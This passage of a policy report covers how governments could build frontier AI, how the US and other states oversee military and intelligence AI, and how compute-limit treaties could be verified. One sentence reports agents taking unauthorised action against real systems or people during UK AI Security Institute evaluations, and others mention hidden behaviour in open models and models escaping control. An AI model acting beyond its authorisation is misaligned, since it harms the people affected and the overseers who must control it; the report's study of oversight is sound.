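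Government machines are also less convenient than a company's. Scientific supercomputers serve many users and are often built for simulations that need very precise arithmetic. On Lux, even a full-system job may get fewer than 4,000 chips, because some of the machine is reserved for permanent services.

### Open models, rented chips and requisition

A government can avoid most of the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model and adapting it, as the Chinese military researchers behind ChatBIT did with Llama. It can run the model on its own computers without the developer's knowledge or consent. Epoch AI describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". But the government would start with a weaker model than the best private ones and would depend on companies, perhaps foreign ones, to keep releasing new versions. It would also have to check the model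 for hidden behaviour.

Renting chips is the fastest way for a government to get the hardware. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A government could sign a similar contract if the capacity were available. Such a contract would also largely avoid the rules on developers, because a company that only rents out chips does not train the model.

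If companies refused, a government could try to requisition what it needed. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets the government put defence orders ahead of others, and this power could extend to chips and cloud services. Seizing a company is much harder. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authority from Congress. Congress could pass a law allowing such a seizure, but the government would have to compensate the owners.

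Taking over a leading AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic would also give a government few chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud partners own virtually all the compute these two companies use. A government that seized OpenAI would get its models and contracts, but would also need Microsoft, Oracle and others to be sure of the data centres. The models alone would still be very valuable, since running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. But the staff could resign, and without them the government would struggle to train a successor.

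Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* describes such a seizure as unlikely in most democracies and argues that nationalisation usually begins gradually, through subsidies, shareholdings and dependence on government contracts. It cites reports that OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. A stake that small would bring in some money but no right to direct the company's research or use its chips. The government would gain AI capacity only if it obtained control of the company or attached conditions about compute to its funding.

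### Alone, with help and after a crash programme

The US government could probably train a large general model on its own today, but it would be well behind the best commercial models. The government would have to take the El Capitan supercomputer away from weapons work and find a team with the right experience, and it would still depend on chips bought from AMD. European governments could do somewhat less with their research machines. The Chinese state's own machines look weaker still, but outsiders know least about them. A secret cluster could let a government do more than this, though the Pentagon's reliance on commercial models in 2026 suggests that the Pentagon had no better model of its own.

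If companies are willing to rent it chips, a government has almost no hardware problem. With 250,000 rented H100-equivalents, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two months. If it also hired an experienced developer to do the work, it might get a model close to the frontier within a year. This is the most realistic way for an exempt project to catch up. The developer would be an AI company, but whether the usual duties applied would depend on the wording of the law and the contract.

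A crash programme could give a government its own frontier cluster. The cost trends that Pilz and colleagues describe imply that a machine with a million H100-equivalents would need a gigawatt of power, about $25 billion of hardware and roughly $10 billion for the building. That is about what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money, and more than 70 times the Senate's proposed budget for Genesis. Enough money can also speed up construction, as it did for Colossus 2, which went from nothing in February 2025 to 560,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. By contrast, nine months after the Department of Energy announced Solstice, Argonne was still asking how to build and finance a centre of that size.

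Even at a company's pace, such a programme would probably take 18 months or more, including the time to recruit staff and run experiments. If the largest company sites kept doubling in size every seven months, they would be about six times bigger by then. To reach the frontier and stay there, the government would have to keep spending on that scale or divert chips from the companies, which would also slow the companies down.

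## How governments oversee their own AI and computing power

A government that trains a model outside the laws that bind firms must still follow its own rules. In the United States, most of these are directives that the president or the defence secretary can rewrite, though Congress has added some duties through the annual defence authorisation act. How far the rules constrain a project depends on who approves the project, who can waive the requirements, who learns of a waiver, and how much of this the public can check.

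### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, the first detailed US rules on AI in military and intelligence work. The accompanying framework banned some uses, such as taking humans out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It also barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. Other high-impact uses needed testing and a risk assessment, and each agency had to send the White House a yearly inventory of them. An agency's chief AI officer could waive the requirements for high-impact uses but not the bans.

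On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced those rules with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It also rescinds the "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The new memorandum requires military and intelligence AI to be reliable and controllable, forbids unlawful surveillance and censorship, and makes commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the law. It has no comparable list of banned uses, and it leaves most of the detail to later documents, including a classified annex due within 90 days.

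The memorandum's most specific waiver procedure concerns which companies may supply AI models, not whether the models are safe. Agencies must prevent companies from disabling or altering AI systems they depend on without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, and must report it in writing within 30 days to the president's advisers on science and national security. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress or the public about the exception.

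A separate policy was meant to govern AI in national security systems, the computers that handle intelligence, classified information or the command of forces. The White House budget office has to write it with the Committee on National Security Systems, which Trump re-established in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026). A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee, and its members include the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence, so the main users of these systems help write the rules for them.

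The policy was due by about 3 September. There was no public sign of it by early December, and it is unclear whether officials missed the deadline or kept the document secret. If they missed it, the agencies have had no common rulebook since June, only the memorandum's broad principles and their own internal policies.

### Civilian agencies

The budget office's rules for the rest of the government are easier to follow. Its main memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, date from April 2025. Under M-25-21, an agency must test a "high-impact" system before using it, assess its effects and arrange human oversight. Software that helps decide who receives a disability benefit would count as high-impact. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing but must inform the budget office within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary of the waiver.

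Both memoranda exclude national security systems, although the White House memorandum of June calls for as much consistency with M-25-21 as is appropriate. Other agencies must publish a list of their individual AI uses, which would include a program that schedules appointments at a veterans' hospital. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish one, so a targeting program would stay off the public list.

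M-25-21's testing duties depend on how an agency uses a system, not on the size of the training run. A civilian laboratory could therefore train a model above California's compute threshold and have none of those duties until it put the model to a high-impact use.

### Who approves an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires approval earlier, before formal development begins. It mainly concerns weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve such a weapon. They must approve it again before the armed forces can field it, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions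 against an enemy who adapts, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, giving its reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected length. The notice must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex and nobody has to publish it. Earlier acts require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any change to the directive and, until the end of 2029, to report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

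On paper this is the strongest US procedure for any kind of military AI, but outsiders know little about how often officials have used it. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense noted that this could mean either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers. In October 2023 the department was still saying little about its reviews (DefenseScoop 2023).

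The directive also leaves out cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. So neither a general-purpose model for a weapons laboratory nor an AI agent that breaks into computers would need the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service explains does not have to mean manual control. A commander's decision to send out a weapon that then picks its own targets could be enough.

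The June memorandum ordered Hegseth to update the directive by about 3 September and to review it every year. No update had become public by early December, so the January 2023 version is probably still in force.

In July, Hegseth created a "direct reporting" manager for unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). His planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs legislation to become a full combatant command. But *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a memo of 30 November stating that if Congress doesn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Some of the command's work could therefore go ahead under existing powers even if Congress refuses to create it.

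### The Pentagon's strategy and the defence acts

Hegseth set the Pentagon's priorities in an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January 2026. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The strategy also created a board that can waive internal requirements holding back AI projects, unless a statute imposes them. The Pentagon published the strategy, but no list of the board's waivers has appeared.

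This makes the duties in defence acts more valuable, because the board can't waive them. The act for 2026 requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027, and to assess the department's major systems by January 2028. Companies will release many new models before then. Congress specified the topics to assess, including performance, security and ethics, but left the Pentagon to set the standards.

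The act's definition of a "major system" also leaves out systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems used only for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that these may include some of the most powerful systems and some of the hardest to monitor. A frontier model that thirty weapons scientists used only for research would be exempt from the mandatory assessment on both grounds.

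Another section requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. By 31 January 2027, the committee must give Congress a policy on evaluating and controlling such systems. It has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. At the end of June 2026, almost three months after the deadline for setting it up, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had done so.

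The Pentagon must also write standards to protect AI systems from insiders, tampering and poisoned training data, and apply them to contractors that develop or host AI for it. It must weigh the benefits of the standards against how much they would slow the work. This requirement is one of the few statutory rules that could cover a secret commissioned model while a contractor is still training it.

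Lawfare reports that the 2026 act requires each intelligence agency to track the safety and lawfulness of the AI it buys and builds, and orders common testing standards based on risk. Covering in-house systems matters because most other AI rules don't mention them.

A new US defence act may add more oversight. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate committee's June draft would write the Directive 3000.09 reviews into law and create a repository of system failures and near misses. The House committee's version deferred more to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but it was not yet law. The contents list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on the availability of the Pentagon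 test office's annual reports and on a pilot programme to protect the data in AI systems.

The Senate draft would require that test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to check autonomous weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two thirds. Testing rules will have little effect if the office has too few engineers to run the tests.

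### Who decides what government supercomputers train

Scientists compete for time on the Energy Department's public computers. The largest programme, INCITE, distributes up to 60% of the time on the leading computers at Oak Ridge and Argonne. Applicants describe their research and the computing hours it needs, outside experts judge the science, and laboratory staff check that the software will run efficiently. The department publishes a list of the winning projects and their hours. A smaller programme serves the department's priorities, and the laboratories' directors award the remaining time at their discretion.

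These reviews are fairly open, but their purpose is to choose good science. Laboratory staff check for sensitive data and export-controlled work. The published criteria do not cover whether a finished model could help someone make a biological weapon, or how well the team will protect its parameters from theft. California's SB 53 requires large companies to address both in their safety frameworks.

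Much less is public about classified machines. The three nuclear weapons laboratories share El Capitan through an internal process, and outsiders can't see which projects get time or how much. Even the budget for the intelligence agencies' computers is secret, although the congressional intelligence committees can examine it.

Congress has some control over the government's new computers because it votes on the money to buy them. It has less control when firms supply computing credits or when private investors finance a computing centre, as the Energy Department hopes they will for its largest planned centre. A laboratory could then get far more computing power than its appropriation would buy.

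No public federal rule requires an agency to report a training run because of its size, or to test the finished model for the dangers that companies must assess under SB 53. Under the Genesis Mission order, the Energy Department must report to the president each year on its platform's users and results, but this is a much looser duty. The White House's June memorandum calls for standard testing methods, an AI test range and a plan to give security agencies enough compute, but it sets no compute threshold for reporting. Its classified annex or an agency's internal rules could set one.

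The closest precedent was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to report plans to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and test results. It also required companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities" to report any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second.

The duty to report models applied to companies, so it did not cover federal agencies. The duty to report computing clusters was worded more broadly, but the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which defines a "person" to include state and local governments without mentioning federal ones. The order could therefore have covered a state university's cluster, but probably not a federal laboratory's. A private company that ran a federal laboratory might have had to report, though there is no public sign that officials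 decided whether it did.

El Capitan, the largest public machine, would have been too small anyway, since its peak speed of about 4.4 × 10^19 operations per second is less than half the threshold. The planned Solstice machine would exceed the threshold, at about 2.5 × 10^20. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule.

### The Super Intelligence Force

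On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He gave it the task of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

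The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so its report is due by early February 2027. It will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

The Force provides internal oversight at most. Its stated purpose is to win the race, and Trump's statement mentions no power to inspect a government laboratory, demand its records or stop a training run. The Force may still have influence, since few officials would ignore a request from the vice president. Clayton has legal powers over the intelligence agencies' budgets and priorities, but they come with his existing job and don't extend to the Energy Department's science laboratories or the command of the armed forces. If the Force examined intelligence projects,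 he would be reviewing agencies he already leads.

### What auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audits government AI. So do inspectors general, who work inside departments but also report to Congress.

GAO's findings suggest that agencies have had trouble even counting their AI. In December 2023 GAO reported that 20 of 23 civilian agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses, but only five had supplied complete information. Two months later it found that one of the two cybersecurity systems in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory was not AI. Reporting may have improved since then, and use has grown. In July 2025 GAO found that reported uses at 11 agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and reported uses of generative AI from 32 to 282.

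The Pentagon told GAO in 2021 that it had at least 685 AI projects, not counting classified ones. In June 2023, GAO found that the department had no common guidance on buying AI, even though it was already spending heavily on the technology.

The inspectors general have looked more closely at security and management. In June 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found that four military organisations and two contractors did not consistently protect the data in their AI projects. For example, some had not enforced strong passwords. In January 2022 the same office reported that managers of the Maven targeting system had supervised its contract without formally documenting how. In December 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI struggled to tell which of the products it bought contained AI.

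These audits show real external and internal scrutiny, but none tested whether a government model could escape control or help someone build a weapon. The public inventories are no substitute because they leave out most military and intelligence work, and they list each system's purpose without recording the compute used to train it. The 3,611 uses that agencies reported in April 2026 therefore provide almost no information about the largest government training runs.

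Auditors also face legal limits. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's audit to protect national security, although Congress must receive notice. GAO has only weak rights to access intelligence work. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general.

### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tested government oversight after serious harm. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Maven had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

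The cause remains in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

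If the intelligence was out of date, an officer working from a paper list could have made the same mistake. AI would matter more if the software put the school on the target list, or if the pace of the strikes left analysts too little time to check it. The public evidence doesn't establish whether either happened.

Biden's framework was formally still in force when the war began, so its conditions on AI casualty estimates should have applied to any that Maven produced. Directive 3000.09 probably did not require a senior review, since Maven helps people choose targets and does not fire weapons itself. Neither rule required the Pentagon to publish an account of what the software did.

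By 26 November, almost nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the Minab strike. It reported faster after an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people. The military published a redacted report the following April and announced that it had disciplined 16 people. Investigators may have given commanders or Congress a secret report on Minab, so people may have faced consequences that were not made public. A yearly report to Congress on civilian casualties, due by 1 May 2027, should cover the strike.

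Other routes to accountability are weak. US courts rarely hear claims from foreign victims of combat, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude on classified networks. The public depends on the Pentagon, which chose the target, to explain what went wrong.

### Britain, the Netherlands and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main AI rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. Their standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army education site. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess risks from the design stage on. The rules therefore cover development as well as use, but the ministry enforces them itself. Parliamentary committees can question ministers and publish reports, but they have no right to inspect military laboratories.

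British intelligence agencies face more outside control. Judges who work with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve the agencies' most intrusive warrants and their retention of large personal datasets. His inspectors check whether the agencies comply. An agency might train a model on such a dataset, so the commissioner can control some of the training data, but he has no specific duty to test the model.

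Britain has also published failures from its own AI work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 incidents, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. The institute is a civilian body that tests mostly commercial models, so its case is not evidence of similar openness about defence projects.

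In the Netherlands, an independent regulator, the CTIVD, supervises both the civilian and the military intelligence services. Its staff can enter the services' premises, search their computer systems and question employees, who must cooperate. In June 2022 it ordered the services to delete five bulk datasets after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Since 2024 it has also been able to stop some operations while they are under way, subject to appeal. Dutch law forbids the services from acting against a person solely because of an automated analysis.

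The CTIVD checks whether the Dutch intelligence services obey the law. It has no specific duty to look for dangerous abilities in AI models, and it doesn't supervise the armed forces outside military intelligence. But its security-cleared staff have examined secret systems for years and publish much of what they find, which weakens the argument that secrecy rules out inspection.

Few countries require anyone who trains a model to evaluate it. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, none of which hosts a frontier developer, and found that only the European Union legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations. In the other nineteen, state laboratories don't need an exemption, because companies have no such duty either.

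China publishes the least about how it oversees its own AI. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs and which has its own discipline and audit bodies. Those bodies investigate weapons programmes. In July 2023 the military's equipment department asked the public for tips about corrupt procurement since 2017, and the party later expelled two former defence ministers. But these corruption cases don't show whether anyone tests military AI models for safety.

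In a 2021 paper for the United Nations, China called for weapons to remain under human control, but no court, regulator or legislature independent of the Communist Party can check whether China's own laboratories comply.

### The record compared

The grades below apply only to published evidence. An agency with a thin public record may still supervise its projects closely.

| Government activity | Internal oversight | External oversight | Published evidence | Main gaps |
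|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian AI | Chief AI officers and the budget office | GAO, Congress and courts | Good: inventories, waiver summaries and audits | Incomplete inventories; testing depends on use |
| US military and intelligence AI | Senior weapons reviews, test office and inspectors general | Defence and intelligence committees; GAO with limited access | Partial: rules and some audits, but few results | Research systems, cyber weapons and small user groups; no public findings on Minab |
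| US government compute | Laboratory allocation panels and Energy Department managers | Congressional budget control | Good for open science, almost none for secret work | No public duty to report or test a large training run |
| UK defence and intelligence AI | Ministry of Defence risk assessments and responsible officers | Parliament; judges and inspectors for intelligence | Partial: rules and inspection reports | No outside inspector for military models |
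| Dutch intelligence AI | The services' own legal checks | CTIVD, with rights of entry and some binding powers | Good on legality, thin on model safety | Other military AI; no specific duty to test models |
| Chinese state AI | Party, discipline and audit bodies | None independent of the party | Almost none | Internal rules, test results and secret training runs |

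## Whether limits on state projects could be agreed and verified

A government that strictly supervised its own AI projects would still struggle to prove this to a rival, and without proof the rival has little reason to limit its own projects. Some arms control treaties address this by letting foreign inspectors into military sites. No AI agreement does so yet, and the Council of Europe's binding AI convention leaves out national defence.

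### What states have signed

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-expert scientific panel on AI but limited it to the non-military domain. The panel can assess how a commercial model might affect jobs or help a terrorist, but not how an air force uses the same model.

Governments have held summits on military AI since 2023, but support from the major powers has declined. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's call for responsible use, in The Hague. China declined to endorse the next document, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country signed the one that 35 governments accepted in Spain in February 2026. More than 50 states have endorsed a separate American declaration from 2023, which calls for armed forces to test military AI rigorously and to be able to switch off systems that don't behave as intended. It covers development as well as use, but it isn't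 binding and gives nobody a right to see the test results.

Talks in Geneva have come closest to binding rules. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years. The UN General Assembly had called on them to finish the elements of a possible agreement. Their expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. On 21 November the parties agreed to draft rules within two years.

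About 100 countries wanted the new rules on killer robots to be binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the compromise lets countries propose either binding or optional rules. ABC News also reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but did not succeed.

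The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 concerns frontier models more directly. Its signatories are the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, ten companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and four nonprofit organisations (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026). *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) describes the risks of frontier models as global and beyond the power of any single state or company to manage. The companies promised to have ways of shutting their models down, but the French safety group CeSIA thinks the document is too weak to be effective, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). There is no public evidence that any of the six governments is training a frontier model, and the United States and China didn't sign.

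### Limits on weapons and limits on training

If states finish the Geneva rules, the rules will restrict how weapons select and attack targets. Like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, they would probably leave out general-purpose models and AI agents that break into computers. A limit on training compute could cover both, but it would not cover a small targeting model for a drone, which takes little compute to train.

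Limits on use are also harder to check. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area before diving at a target, can switch between human approval and AI control depending on the mission. An inspector examining one in its hangar couldn't know which mode it would use in battle. Governments also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. One influential definition includes only systems that exceed human expectations by improving themselves without human involvement, which excludes almost everything in service. Critics of the American definition think it might include naval mines.

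A large training run needs a lot of chips and electricity whatever the model is for, so most proposals for limiting state projects try to limit compute.

### A draft treaty between Washington and Beijing

One of the most detailed drafts, a treaty by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10^22. The United States and China would initially form its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, and a technical body would do the daily work.

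Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, move it into a declared facility and register its chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover many university departments as well as defence ministries. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations but two years to perform 10^24. States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

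A laboratory that wanted to train a model between the two limits would have to show inspectors its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The laboratory could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body could demand copies of the partly trained model or pause the run. If the technical body couldn't determine what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

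The draft treaty allows lighter inspections at sites that matter for national security, with more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies would otherwise resist, though they concede that unequal treatment could make the treaty seem unfair. Lighter inspections would also reduce access at the sites a rival would most want to see.

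If a state suspected a secret project, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, during which officials from another state could watch it and search departing vehicles. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its spies. The draft also permits sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes against a project that breaks the rules.

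Other drafts would allow much larger runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that treaty proposals generally set lower compute thresholds than legislation does. But Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) includes four drafts with numerical limits, and two of them ban training only above 10^27 operations. El Capitan, the largest US government machine, could run for almost two years without breaking that limit, although both drafts would also require licences for much smaller runs. Because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have states meet every year to review the limit.

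Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for their treaty. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint promise by the United States and China not to be the first to use AI in a cyberattack on power grids, banks or hospitals. The two countries set a modest precedent in 2024 by stating that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though neither measure would limit what a laboratory could train.

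### Counting the chips

Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement comply with it. To verify a compute limit, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

Inspectors could start at the factories, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing the circuits. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work for new chips as long as production remains this concentrated.

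Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest but might still leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than 20 supercomputers the size of El Capitan.

A state could evade chip accounting by stockpiling chips before an agreement took effect, buying them through front companies or diverting them from its own factories. China's growing chip industry gives it more opportunity than most countries to divert chips. Manufacturers' sales records and US export controls already provide part of a tracking system, but there is no international register of AI chips.

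### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can look for data centres that a state hasn't declared. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, so it needs large cooling equipment. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look unusual.

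Smaller sites are harder to recognise. A site with 1,000 H100 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 of the chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts. They rely mainly on one test, in which image-recognition software identified every data centre above that size and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites reliably.

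Electricity records provide another clue, because a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has counted 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. A foreign inspector would also depend on records from a utility that the suspected government might control.

A government could hide a data centre underground, inside a factory or on a base with its own power station. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could confidently rule out a state hiding a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Satellite monitoring is the most mature of these methods, and it doesn't require the other state's consent. But satellites can't show whether a data centre is training an AI model, running one or simulating the weather.

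### Inspectors on site

Inspectors inside a declared data centre could count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras and seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, already does similar work, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

A state can most easily defeat inspectors by keeping the forbidden work at a site they don't know about. It could also delay their entry, claim that part of a building is too secret to show, or remove evidence before they arrive. These techniques are well established. There is no international inspectorate for AI, and states would have to agree on what its staff could examine.

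Inspectors who count chips also learn little about how the owner uses them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that computing power has many more ordinary uses than the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. A data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model without visible change to the building.

### Checking what the chips are doing

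In a typical large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that tracks this rhythm as it drifts and tested it on a simulated data centre. From five minutes of readings, it recognised at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with false alarms 1% of the time. The software needs only two power readings a second, which inspectors could take from a meter on the site's supply cable without trusting the operator.

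Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of disguising the training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per step succeeded. It could hide the training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. A cheating state would therefore need roughly two to four times as many chips, which would make the site harder to hide.

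These results come from simulations, not measurements at a working data centre. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. The method also assumes the chips work in step, so training that lets them work more independently would be harder to detect.

The *Fingerprinting* proposal uses data traffic instead. An inspector's device would record a timestamp and a "hash", a short code that changes if the data changes, for all data entering or leaving the data centre. The inspector could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches those codes, so the device would not have to store the secret data. The proposal wouldn't detect undeclared data centres, so a state could evade it by using one.

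The chips themselves could also record the work they do. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think this would eventually give inspectors the most information. But a state might tamper with the chips, or fear that the country that designed them had built in a way to spy on it. Scher and colleagues expect it will take another two to five years to develop chip features that are secure against a competent government.

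Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, including chip features, power meters and interviews with staff. They expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. States could start using the methods that rely on people much sooner.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

An engineer at a secret data centre could reveal its location, its purpose and who ordered it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that whistleblowers and interviews can test whether a project keeps promises too vague for a technical check, such as its safety commitments. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

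A government could try to hide an AI project by keeping the team small, choosing loyal staff, housing them at a closed site or threatening their relatives. But a frontier project needs people with rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. A foreign intelligence agency might notice if many of them disappeared into government work.

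States could set up reporting channels and interviews without new technology, but nobody can predict how well they would work. Baker and colleagues note that the effectiveness of these measures depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Most of these methods are easier to use against a company than a state. A government investigating a company can get search warrants, tax records and electricity bills. When the government is the suspect, it controls those records and may also control the police who are supposed to protect whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, which would be very important in practice.

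### What a run of 10^26 operations would look like

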